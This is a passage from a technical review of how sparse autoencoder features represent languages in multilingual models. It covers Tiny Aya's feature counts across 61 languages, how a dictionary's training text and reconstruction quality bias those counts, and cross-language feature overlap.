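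In one error with Llama, the method classified a German sentence about the chess player Olga Girya as Russian. The sentence gives her name in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a Russian feature in layer 10 fires on both. The feature evidently responds to more than Cyrillic script, but it can also fire on a Russian name in a German sentence, so its label doesn't fully describe its role.

### When the model settles on an output language

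Features that detect the language of a text may not control which language the model writes next. *Language Defaults Before Content* uses translation to study the choice of output language. It pairs a translation prompt that the model handles well with one that has the same content but that the model handles badly. The researchers copy the last token's activation vector from the better prompt into the same position in the worse one, one layer at a time. They also copy from an unrelated sentence to separate the effect of language from that of content.

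In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, the process has three stages:

- **English default:** At layers 15 and 16, copying from a prompt with English as its target switches many outputs to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence works equally well, so the effect does not depend on content.
- **Content:** From layer 17, a vector from the matching sentence helps more than one from an unrelated sentence. On a reading-comprehension test, copying the matching vector gives 71% accuracy at this layer, up from 22% one layer earlier.
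- **Final language:** The choice between non-English targets mostly emerges at layers 22 to 24.

The order is the same in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though the layers differ and the stages are less distinct in Llama. This order is broadly consistent with the middle-to-late position of the language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B.

However, changing sparse features did not reproduce the switch to English. In the Gemma model, copying the full vector or adding an average difference made 76% to 97% of outputs English, while adding or ablating selected features left the share at its normal 0% to 5%. Sets of up to 100 features also failed, so the cause was not simply too few features. Together, the directions of the top 50 features account for only about half of the English-switch direction at layers 15 and 16, compared with 80% at layer 13.

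For two pairs of closely related languages, Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and Ukrainian and Russian, the top 50 features at layers 24 and 25 account for more than 90% of the direction separating the languages, but adding or ablating them does not change the output language. Even copying the full vector changes only 6% to 7% of outputs. The output language may depend on other token positions, so these results are weak evidence that the features don't matter.

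These results are compatible with the ablation studies, because a feature could help the model continue in French without causing it to start in French. Ablating a French feature tests whether the model's predictions of French text depend on it, whereas the copying experiment tests whether one vector at the end of a prompt can determine the output language.

The comparison is also limited because the dictionaries reconstruct the original vectors closely for Gemma but poorly for Llama 3.1 8B, where the researchers found no feature exclusive to one language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* found strong candidates in that model, but it used a smaller dictionary and averages over whole sentences.

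*Language Defaults Before Content* is also unusual in including Kashmiri and Khmer. When the Gemma model was asked to translate from English into Kashmiri, a language detector identified its output as Hindi in 91.8% of cases. Some of these may be detector errors, because the Kashmiri in this test uses the same script as Hindi. But the model also translates into Kashmiri very badly, and almost any copied vector shifts its output towards another language. For such a language, the model may have no stable output setting that a feature could control.

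### Removing language identity from search embeddings

A multilingual search system represents each text as a vector, called an embedding, and retrieves passages whose embeddings are close to the query's. If embeddings encode language as well as meaning, passages in the query's language have an advantage even when they are irrelevant. Kim and colleagues try to remove this advantage by zeroing features that fire on at least 99.9% of texts in a language. They train their dictionary on equal amounts of text in ten languages, whereas the Llama dictionaries were trained on English-heavy data.

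On a pool of parallel passages, the average ranking score rose from 0.536 to 0.653, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Passing the embeddings through the autoencoder without removing anything gave 0.541, so reconstruction alone does not explain the gain. For Chinese queries, the average number of irrelevant Chinese passages in the top 20 fell from 17.0 to 5.3.

The score improved only when Kim and colleagues removed features that passed the threshold in several languages as well as those that passed it in just one. Removing only the single-language features lowered the score to 0.518. Much of the language signal may therefore be in features shared by groups of languages, which a search for single-language features would miss.

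The benefit also depends on the threshold and the embedding model. Lowering the threshold from 99.9% to 99.5% reduced the score to 0.087, presumably because the lower threshold removed features that carry meaning. With a different embedding model, the score rose only from 0.540 to 0.543. Kim and colleagues report especially large gains for languages with distinct scripts. The score for Chinese queries doubled, but the score for Russian queries on the same test rose only from 0.274 to 0.277.

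### Languages and features outside the searches

Interventions of this kind can show that identity features exist and affect predictions, as they did for Korean and Portuguese, but they provide much less evidence about languages with little text. The three searches for language-specific features cover 16 languages in total, none with as little text as Khmer or Kinyarwanda. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* acknowledges this gap. Andrylie and colleagues chose four of their languages partly because Llama 3.2 1B performs reasonably well in them, which favours languages the model has already learned.

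The frequency filter can exclude grammar features as well as features for particular concepts. Because at most 32 features are active on each token, fewer than 320 per layer can meet the 10% minimum in any one language. A feature for a common Kinyarwanda verb ending could fire only in Kinyarwanda and be important to the model, yet fire too rarely to be counted.

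## A count of features across 61 languages

Cohere Labs' study of the model Tiny Aya covers 61 languages, including Yoruba, Malagasy, Javanese and Amharic, and appears to be the broadest count of SAE features so far. It classifies features by which languages they fire in and sets no minimum firing frequency, so it can include grammar features that a frequency filter would remove. Most features fire across many languages. More surprisingly, an average Irish token activates about seven times as many features as a Gujarati one.

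### A model built for many languages

Three researchers carried out the study in Expedition Tiny Aya, which Cohere (2026) describes as a mentor-supported research programme. The model's developers tried to stop the largest languages from dominating it. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they weighted the tokenizer's training text by language family and script as well as by the amount available. Their tokenizer splits Gujarati and Khmer into fewer pieces than the tokenizers of three rival small models do. They also balanced the low-resource languages in the pretraining text.

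Balanced training has not produced equal ability across languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and finds that ability is strongly skewed towards languages with very large amounts of text. Tiny Aya's developers do not list some of the test languages, such as Abkhaz, which may explain part of the skew. On open-ended questions in 66 languages, Tiny Aya's scores varied less than those of other small models, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points against 24.9 for Gemma 3 4B.

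The dictionary has 16,384 features and reconstructs the activation vector at layer 28 of 36. Cohere Labs trained it on a balanced sample of CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web text, whereas the Llama 3.2 1B dictionaries were trained mostly on English. The Cohere Labs dictionary explains 95% of the variance in the activations, and only 0.1% of its features are dead. Both figures are averages over all languages, so they do not show whether the dictionary reconstructs activations as well for Yoruba text as for English.

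During training, the researchers used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens. This fixes the average at 64 features per token but lets individual tokens have more or fewer. For the measurements, they switched to fixed JumpReLU thresholds, which were looser, allowing about 140 features per token. The number of active features can therefore differ between languages.

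The study covers one layer, one dictionary width and one random seed. Andrylie and colleagues found that the balance of shared and language-specific features changed with depth in Llama 3.2 1B, so the mix at layer 28 of Tiny Aya may not hold at other layers.

### What the features respond to

Cohere Labs ran the dictionary on about 1,000 parallel FLORES-200 sentences in each language. These are the results for Global, the version of Tiny Aya meant for all regions.

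| Class | Features | Share of dictionary (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 12,504 | 76.3 | Ordinal numbers in six scripts |
| Mixed | 2,640 | 16.1 | None given |
| Script-specific | 975 | 6.0 | Thai script |
| Language-specific | 226 | 1.4 | Nepali verb endings |

Another 39 features fall in no class, presumably because they never fired on the test sentences.

Shared features clearly dominate, but the 76% figure is rough. Loose thresholds include weak activations, and Cohere Labs notes that some features count as universal only because they activate weakly in many languages. The test text may also make languages look more alike, since the same names and Latin-letter technical terms appear in every FLORES translation.

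These percentages describe the dictionary as a whole. They do not show how many of the 12,504 universal features fire on text in a low-resource language such as Gujarati, or whether that number is lower than for English.

The language-specific features that Cohere Labs checked by hand look more like grammar features than identity features. One responds to the Javanese relative pronoun *sing*, another to German pronouns and particles such as *sie* and *zu*, and a third to Nepali verb endings. The automatic labels on other features are less reliable. For example, one feature labelled as Japanese politeness fires most strongly on a Tamil token.

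The thresholds also work badly for languages that don't share their script, such as Thai, because the share of a feature's firing in the script should equal the share in the language. The Thai-script feature can then count as script-specific only if that share is between 50% and 60%, or if the script rule overrides the language rule. If the script rule takes priority, Thai, Gujarati and Tamil could never have a language-specific feature, and many of the 975 script-specific features might be specific to one language.

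### Active features per token

Activation density, the average number of features active per token, ranges from about 645 in Irish to 90 in Gujarati. Welsh has 398, Malagasy and Yoruba each have 218, and English has 143. Even without Irish and Welsh, the highest density is about 2.4 times the lowest.

Token fragmentation could affect a language's density, but the two are only weakly correlated. Cohere Labs compared the rankings of the 61 languages on both measures and found a Spearman correlation of −0.16, where 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings and 0 means no relationship. With 61 languages, a value this small is compatible with no relationship. The languages with Indic scripts have the most fragmented text but are among the least dense.

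Cohere Labs assumed that fragmentation, if it were the cause, would raise density. Fragmentation could also lower density, because a token covering a single letter carries less information than one covering a whole word and may need fewer features. When features are counted per character instead of per token, Gujarati rises to the middle of the ranking with about 74 features per character, while Irish has 223 and other European languages have about 30. These figures imply that a Gujarati token covers about 1.2 characters and an Irish token about 2.9. Small tokens may explain much of Gujarati's low density, but Irish stays far above other European languages on either measure.

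Characters are also a biased unit, because scripts differ in how much of a word one character represents. Counting features per sentence would avoid both problems, because FLORES has the same sentences in every language.

Cohere Labs does not know why density varies so much. The model may do more work on some languages or represent the same information several times, or the dictionary may need many weak features to reconstruct them. Verma and colleagues limited the influence of weak features in Gemma's JumpReLU dictionaries by keeping only the 200 strongest on each token. The same limit in Tiny Aya would cut the average for Irish by more than two-thirds and probably leave the average for Gujarati close to 90. Most of the gap between the two languages could therefore come from features outside the 200 strongest on Irish tokens.

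### How density distorts the count

Raw firing counts inflate the shares of languages that produce more feature activations per token. Suppose a feature accounts for one in every 1,000 feature activations in both Irish and Gujarati and never fires in other languages. It is no more specific to Irish than to Gujarati. But 1,000 Irish tokens produce about 645,000 feature activations, while 1,000 Gujarati tokens produce about 90,000. The feature therefore fires about 645 times in Irish and 90 times in Gujarati, so Irish accounts for 645/735, or 88%, of its firing, well above the 60% threshold for a language-specific feature.

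The same error can hide a feature that belongs to a low-density language. A feature that accounted for three in every 1,000 activations in Gujarati and one in every 1,000 in Irish would fire 270 times in Gujarati and 645 times in Irish. It would look Irish-specific by raw count, with 70% of its firing in Irish. Dividing each count by the language's density gives a ratio of three to one in favour of Gujarati, which makes the feature Gujarati-specific with a share of 75%.

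This error is most likely for features that fire in only a few languages. A feature that accounted for an equal fraction of activations in Irish, English, Hindi and Gujarati would still have 66% of its raw firing in Irish. If it also accounted for that fraction in Yoruba, the Irish share would fall to 54% and the feature would no longer pass the threshold.

Cohere Labs first found 941 language-specific features, 752 of them for Irish. Correcting for density reduced the total to 226, with 93 for Irish. The count for the other 60 languages also fell, from 189 to 133, so the correction did not reveal many missed features for low-density languages. Irish and Welsh together still have 52% of the corrected total. Of the other 59 languages, 40 have at most one feature each, and the remaining 19 average roughly four to six.

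The correction may be partly wrong to treat density as a source of error. A feature that fires on 10% of Irish tokens and 1.4% of Gujarati tokens shows no preference for either language after correction, but a token on which it fires is still far more likely to be Irish. If the model does use more features for Irish, dividing by density removes part of a real difference.

### Low-resource languages at both ends of the range

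Density does not separate low-resource languages from the rest. The table lists each language's density, its share of Global's post-training data, and Global's score for translating FLORES sentences from English into that language. The last two figures come from Salamanca and colleagues. The score measures character overlap with a reference translation and has a maximum of 1.

| Language | Active features per token | Share of post-training data (%) | Translation score |
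|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 645 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| Welsh | 398 | 1.1 | 0.58 |
| Malagasy | 218 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Yoruba | 218 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Maltese | 215 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Polish | 215 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| English | 143 | 13.8 | Not applicable |
| Hindi | 103 | 1.7 | 0.50 |
| Marathi | 101 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| Gujarati | 90 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

Irish and Gujarati have almost the same share of post-training data and similar translation scores, but very different densities. Yoruba and Malagasy have about the same density as Polish, although Polish has far more text on the web and Global translates into Yoruba much worse than into Malagasy or Polish. However, translation scores are only roughly comparable across languages, and the languages' shares of pretraining text, from which the model learns most, may have been less even than their shares of post-training data.

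Language family matches the pattern more closely than scarcity of text does. The two densest languages are Celtic, and the four least dense (Gujarati, Marathi, Hindi and Nepali) are closely related South Asian languages. Hindi has almost the same density as Nepali (105), despite having much more text.

Counts of language-specific neurons in other models only partly agree with this. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE, the entropy measure, to 12 mid- and low-resource languages in three models. Welsh had the most language-specific neurons in all three, with 6,020 in Llama 3.1 8B, 8,239 in Mistral Nemo 12B and 5,820 in Aya Expanse 8B. Some property of Welsh, or of the Welsh text available for training, may therefore produce high counts regardless of the model or method.

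Nepali came third in all three models despite its low density in Tiny Aya, probably partly because Gurgurov and colleagues included no other Indic language. Neurons that respond equally to Nepali and Hindi would therefore count as Nepali ones. Welsh also had no Celtic relative in the comparison. Georgian has its own script but had the fewest neurons in two of the three models, so a distinctive script does not guarantee a high count.

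*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found large differences between languages and models. Quechua, Swahili and Tamil had very high proportions of language-specific neurons in some models, while English had the fewest in every model. The paper suggests that limited training text or linguistic complexity may explain this. But if complexity were the only cause, the same languages should rank high in every model.

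*Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) finds that neurons in Llama 3 fire most often on low-resource Uralic languages and least often on low-resource Indo-European ones, and proposes that models activate more neurons for languages they process less easily. The feature counts in Tiny Aya do not follow this division, since Irish and Gujarati are both Indo-European but lie at opposite ends of the range.

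### Regional versions of the model

Extra training on a group of languages might give the model new features for them, or only change how it uses existing ones. Tiny Aya is useful for studying this because it also comes in three regional versions, Fire for South Asia, Earth for Africa and West Asia, and Water mainly for Asia-Pacific. Cohere Labs trained a separate dictionary on each.

| Version | Universal | Mixed | Script-specific | Language-specific |
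|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 12,504 | 2,640 | 975 | 226 |
| Fire | 12,909 | 2,504 | 717 | 233 |
| Earth | 12,631 | 2,680 | 844 | 197 |
| Water | 12,518 | 2,791 | 832 | 203 |

The counts show no evidence that regional training creates new features. Fire has the fewest script-specific features, even though its nine South Asian languages use seven scripts. But Salamanca and colleagues built each regional version by merging a regionally trained model with the global one, so some similarity among the models was likely.

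Similar totals can also come from different features. Cohere Labs trained the four dictionaries separately, so feature 100 in one has no connection with feature 100 in another. Earth is the hardest case to judge because the dictionaries' training text contained no Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa or Zulu, which are six of the ten African languages that Tiny Aya supports.

Cohere Labs has announced a follow-up study that uses a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on two models. Because each feature has the same identity in both models, researchers can check whether it is active in only one. The follow-up does not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

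### Thai features and the quality of Thai answers

A model can have features for a language and still handle it badly. Thai is a useful test because it is one of Tiny Aya's weaker languages. Global scores 0.31 for translation into Thai, compared with 0.43 for Gemma 3 4B. Cohere Labs collected 30 answers from Global to open-ended Thai prompts, and 29 of the answers stayed in Thai. When asked about Ayutthaya, Thailand's former royal capital, the model answered in fluent Thai with an invented biography of an Indian television actress.

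The researchers compared how strongly the Thai features fired on each answer with the answer's quality score, given mainly by another language model, Cohere's Command A. The Spearman correlation was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.41. With 30 answers, the researchers could rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one. The features fired about as strongly on the model's Thai answers, including the invented ones, as on human-written Thai from FLORES, and fired less strongly only on the answer that switched out of Thai. Active Yoruba or Khmer features would therefore be poor evidence that the model writes those languages well.

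A different measure, the entropy of the activations, had a correlation of −0.41 with the rate of repeated four-token sequences. When an answer became repetitive, the model's activity was concentrated in fewer features. Entropy did not detect factual errors.

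## How the autoencoder's own training text shapes the counts

A feature count measures the autoencoder's dictionary and is only indirect evidence about the language model. If a search finds no feature for a Kinyarwanda verb ending, the model may not represent that ending, or the autoencoder may not have learned the direction the model uses for it. The training text partly determines which directions the autoencoder misses.

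### Why dictionaries miss rare directions

Training reduces the average reconstruction error, so the value of a new feature is roughly how often its direction occurs multiplied by the squared error the feature removes each time it fires.

If the training tokens followed the page shares in Common Crawl, a verb ending that appears on one in 20 Kinyarwanda tokens would appear on about one in 670,000 tokens overall. A topic that comes up on one in 1,000 English tokens would appear on about one in 2,400. If the two features were equally strong, learning the English topic would reduce the total reconstruction error about 270 times as much, even though the verb ending is 50 times as common within its own language. With equal amounts of text in 21 languages, the verb ending would be more common overall, appearing on one in 420 tokens compared with one in 21,000 for the English topic. The autoencoder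 also learns a rare feature slowly, because so few tokens provide a useful training signal for it.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a more general result. They assume that a model builds each vector from a few of $M$ fixed directions, which they call atomic features, and they ask which of these a dictionary with room for only $m$ will contain. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which direction $i$ is active, with the directions numbered from most to least common. The combined frequency of all directions after the first $m$ is

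$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

If the data meet certain conditions and the sparsity is right, a dictionary of size $m$ with close to the lowest possible error recovers every direction for which

$$p_i \geq C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Because $T(m)$ falls as the dictionary grows, the guarantee extends to less and less common directions. The theorem gives no value for $C$, so it does not tell researchers how wide a dictionary must be to include a particular Kinyarwanda feature. A direction below the threshold may still appear, and in simulations the dictionaries recovered many more directions than the theorem guarantees.

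Experiments support the idea that frequency affects which features a dictionary learns. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn whole texts into embeddings. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a close match in every larger dictionary, and frequent features were more likely to persist. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, and features that were frequent in both collections were more likely to match.

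Applying this theory to languages is an inference, because the experiments compare dictionary sizes and kinds of text rather than languages, and the comparison between collections leaves out the one multilingual dataset. The experiments also use finished embeddings instead of the activations inside a language model. If the theory does apply to languages, a much wider dictionary, or one trained on more text in the language, could help test whether a direction missing from an English-heavy dictionary is also missing from the model. The direction should appear in such a dictionary if the model uses it, but in neither kind if the model lacks it.

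The theory also suggests how a dictionary could create an apparent language-identity feature. When directions usually occur together, a small dictionary can save space by merging them. One of the 4,096-feature dictionaries has a single feature for the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, while the 131,072-feature dictionary has separate features for them. In an English-heavy sample, Kinyarwanda's common grammar, its spelling patterns and any direction for the language itself would all appear on the same few tokens, so a small dictionary might use one feature for all of them. That feature would fire on most Kinyarwanda text and look like an identity feature, even if the model represents Kinyarwanda in as much detail as English.

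This kind of merging could help explain why the languages missing from the autoencoder's listed training text had the most language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B. Andrylie and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The text behind the public dictionaries

Most researchers use dictionaries that others have released, so one choice of training text can affect many studies. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 on the text mix that Google used to pretrain Gemma 1, which they describe as predominantly English. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Llama Scope* (2024) covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)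 compares these four collections and adds one for the chat versions of Qwen3. The table also includes the dictionaries for Tiny Aya and those that Andrylie and colleagues used, which came from the research group EleutherAI.

| Dictionaries | Language models | Text used to train the dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Gemma 1's pretraining mix, mainly English |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Proprietary |
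| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, mostly English |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3.2 1B | RedPajama-v2, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Proprietary sample of Qwen's pretraining data |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 chat versions | FineWeb-Edu, English |
| Cohere Labs | Tiny Aya | Balanced multilingual sample of CulturaX |

The Tiny Aya dictionaries are the best suited to low-resource languages, although their training text lacks six of the African languages the model supports. If an autoencoder's training text is proprietary, outside researchers cannot check how much Tamil or Swahili it contains, but they can still measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations on text in those languages.

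### Reconstruction quality by language

One way to measure reconstruction is to replace a model's activations with the dictionary's version and see how much worse its predictions become. Lieberum and colleagues did this with Gemma on several parts of the Pile, a large text collection. The loss rose most on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages, and least on formulaic mathematics problems. The researchers suggest this is because the training text was mostly English. Each comparison is between Gemma with and without the dictionary, so the result does not simply reflect how badly Gemma predicts these languages. But Europarl is also unusual in style and subject, and the test does not separate its languages.

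Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, give separate figures for nine languages. They trained a dictionary on 250 million tokens of the mostly English Pile, using the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, before using it to study shared grammar features. Their measure, loss recovered, is

$$\frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{zero}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{zero}}}$$

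where $L_{\text{original}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{reconstructed}}$ is its loss with the dictionary's reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when every activation at that layer is zero. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction works as well as the original.

| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 0.929 |
| English | 0.926 |
| Indonesian | 0.921 |
| German | 0.903 |
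| Dutch | 0.900 |
| Japanese | 0.876 |
| Finnish | 0.858 |
| Turkish | 0.852 |
| Chinese | 0.812 |

The shortfall for Chinese is about 2.5 times that for English, so a count of features in this dictionary would leave out more of what the model does with Chinese. Even a high score can correspond to substantial damage, because the score is measured against zeroing a whole layer, which is a severe baseline. If the normal loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 12, a score of 0.93 would mean a loss of 2.7, which doubles the perplexity. A score of 0.81 would mean a loss of 3.9, which raises the perplexity to nearly seven times its normal value.

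The amount of text in each language does not fully explain the ranking. French scores slightly higher than English even though the training text is mostly English, and Chinese scores lowest although it has far more text on the web than Finnish. Writing systems, tokenization and word structure may all contribute, but nine languages are too few to separate their effects. The loss with zeros can also differ between languages, so small gaps in score are weak evidence of a real difference. None of the nine languages has as little text as Tamil or Khmer.

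Dictionaries trained on similar amounts of text can still have different errors. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports small dictionaries trained on 300,000 to 420,000 tokens of reasoning problems per language. On the first set of problems, the mean squared error was 0.136 for English, 0.252 for Arabic and 0.798 for Chinese. The dictionaries explained more than 99.6% of the variance in every case, so a reader who saw only that measure might miss the difference.

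### English-only and multilingual dictionaries compared

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) isolates the effect of training text by comparing two sets of JumpReLU dictionaries for the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One set was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on an equal mix of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including Tibetan, Maltese and Afrikaans. The architecture, settings and number of training steps are identical. Each corpus contains 2.1 billion tokens, but training used only about 123 million (30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens), or around 6 million per language for the multilingual dictionaries.

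The experiment measures steering rather than counting features. For each language, the researchers calculate a version of the difference in means, $\nu$, for every feature. They then prompt the model to translate an English sentence into one language and, while it translates, add the $\nu$ values for a different language to the feature activations to steer it towards that language. A language detector checks the output language, and COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, compares the output with a translation in the intended language.

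The table gives averages over all pairs of non-English languages at the two layers the paper highlights for each model. "Public" means Gemma Scope or Llama Scope.

| Model and layer | Intended language, multilingual (%) | Intended language, English-only (%) | Intended language, public (%) | COMET, multilingual | COMET, English-only | COMET, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 54.4 | 52.2 | 45.0 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 61.8 |
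| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 24.3 | 21.7 | 25.3 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 0.5 | 66.3 | 60.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 57.0 | 60.9 | 0.1 | 73.3 | 71.6 | 2.7 |

Multilingual training improved translation quality in all four cases, by between 0.4 and 5.8 points. On the output-language measure, it led to gains of two to three points in Gemma but losses of about four points in Llama. The paper concludes that multilingual dictionaries consistently do better on both measures, but its output-language figures for Llama do not support this.

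These averages are weak evidence about low-resource languages, because most of the 20 target languages have plenty of text. The paper shows per-language results only as heatmaps of the change relative to the public dictionaries, and it gives no numbers for Tibetan or Maltese. A large benefit for those two languages could barely change the average.

Steering can also work well without a feature for the target language. The method combines differences across the whole dictionary, so many loosely related features could add up to a Tibetan direction even if none responds specifically to Tibetan. It also adds back whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which protects the output from reconstruction errors. An English-only dictionary could therefore steer fairly well and still give a poor count of Tibetan features. Both sets of dictionaries are public, so applying one classification rule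 to both would test this directly.

Steering with Llama Scope's features almost never produced the intended language. The paper also measures how distinct the languages are at each layer and finds them less distinct in Llama Scope's features than in the raw activations, so the dictionary loses information about language that the model holds. The paper attributes this to a combination of English-heavy training text and the autoencoder's design. English text cannot be the whole explanation, because dictionaries trained only on English steered the same model well. The researchers also used one steering strength for all dictionaries on a given model, which may have suited some better than others.

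### Differences between training runs

Two autoencoders trained on the same text can learn different features if they start from different random values, or seeds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose in which only 30% of features in Llama 3 8B recurred between runs. Delisle and Tan found higher rates of 47% to 63% in five models. They count a feature as recurring if the other autoencoder has a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it, where 1 means the same direction.

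A feature that doesn't recur across runs may still capture something real. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that groups of features largely span the same space in different runs even when the individual features differ. One run might divide the same information about Yoruba into three features and another into five. Comparing counts from single runs would make this look like a real difference.

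Some models produce very large activations at a few token positions, often the first, and a single direction can then account for up to 99.9% of the variance. Each autoencoder training run may reconstruct that direction with different features. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damages predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

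The effect on the language studies is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Of the top 50 features, 87% recurred in Gemma 2 2B, 92% in Gemma 2 9B and 56% in Llama 3.1 8B. Searches for language-specific features also select by differences between languages, whereas the unstable features mostly represent a direction that dominates the activations in general. The unstable features make up about 1% of those in use, so they are unlikely to change a large count much. They matter more when a researcher picks a handful of features by their effect on the model.

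Large activations can also make reconstruction look better than it is. If the dominant direction carries a share $w_1$ of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is approximately

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w_1}$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The 95% explained variance reported for Tiny Aya could have a similar problem. If one direction carried 90% of that model's variance and was reconstructed perfectly, half of the remaining variance would be unexplained. Cohere Labs does not report how much variance the largest direction carries.

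Delisle and Tan reduce the problem by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raises the share of the top 50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. They trained and tested on English Wikipedia articles, so their experiments do not show whether features for low-resource languages are less stable. Peng and colleagues found a link between frequency and matching, which suggests that these features would be less stable, at least when the languages are rare in the training text.

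### Comparisons within one dictionary

An imperfect dictionary can still support comparisons between languages. If the same dictionary produces more language-specific features for Vietnamese than for Russian, the gap cannot be due to a difference in width, sparsity or training method. Such comparisons are strongest when the dictionary fits both texts about equally well. They are weaker for English and Yoruba, because an English-trained dictionary may reconstruct Yoruba much less accurately.

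Positive findings are also more reliable than negative ones. If a feature learned from English text fires on both the English and Yoruba versions of sentences about bridges, but not on other Yoruba sentences, that is good evidence that the model uses a common direction, even if the dictionary represents Yoruba poorly. If the feature stays off for the Yoruba versions, the model may be using another direction that the dictionary never learned.

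Overlap scores can be biased in either direction. A dictionary with no Yoruba features represents Yoruba text with features learned from other languages, which can make the overlap with English look too high. But a TopK dictionary must use a fixed number of features on every token, and may include poorly fitting ones that do not fire on the English translation, which would make the overlap look too low.

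### Checks for a low-resource language

A count of Yoruba or Khmer features should come with the autoencoder's reconstruction error on text in that language and on parallel English sentences. Two useful measures are the rise in the model's loss when reconstructions replace the original activations, and the variance explained, if it excludes any dominant direction. If the error is much larger in Khmer than in English, a low count of Khmer features is weak evidence that the model has few.

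The count also needs repeating at several widths. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the guide to its dictionaries for a Gemma 3 chat model, lists widths of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features, each at several levels of sparsity. The number of active features per token should stay similar across widths, or a change in sparsity could look like an effect of width. For two of its models, *Qwen-Scope* offers a narrow dictionary with 50 active features per token and a wide one with 100, so comparing them would mix the effects of width and sparsity.

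A wider dictionary may contain more Khmer features because the narrow one missed some, or because it splits one feature into several or learns common combinations of features the narrow one already had. Lieberum and colleagues found that features in wider dictionaries generally fire less often. A fixed rule such as SAE-LAPE's 10% minimum could therefore remove more of them, and the count could fall even as the dictionary improved.

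Repeating the training with several seeds would give a range of counts for each language and show which features recur. Neither Cohere Labs nor Andrylie and colleagues report one. If Irish has 93 language-specific features in one run and 60 in another, a difference of three between two other languages means very little.

The most direct way to check the training text's effect is to add more text in the language and keep everything else the same. Researchers can also train a simple classifier on the model's raw activations. If it can tell singular from plural nouns in Khmer sentences it has not seen, the activations contain information about that distinction, whether or not the autoencoder has a feature for it. Running the same classifier on the reconstructed activations would show whether the autoencoder preserves that information.

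## The same sentence in several languages

If a low-resource language has fewer shared concept features, some of the features that fire on an English sentence should not fire on its translation into that language. The fairest test keeps the meaning fixed and changes one other property at a time. Serbian suits this test because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one to the other without changing a word. Karne compares both forms of Serbian with English and Russian.

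### Overlap when one property changes

Karne took 300 sentences on news, travel and educational topics, with professional Russian and Serbian translations, from FLORES+, a newer version of FLORES. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reworded the English sentences and translated the rewordings. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English rewordings, 91% of the Russian translations and 71% of the Serbian ones unchanged, and corrected the rest. Karne ran every version through Gemma 3 27B and compared the active sets at all 62 layers, using dictionaries of 16,384 features.

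| What differs | Sentences compared | Mean Jaccard overlap | Features in common, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English and reworded English | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian in Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English and reworded Russian | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 | 5 |

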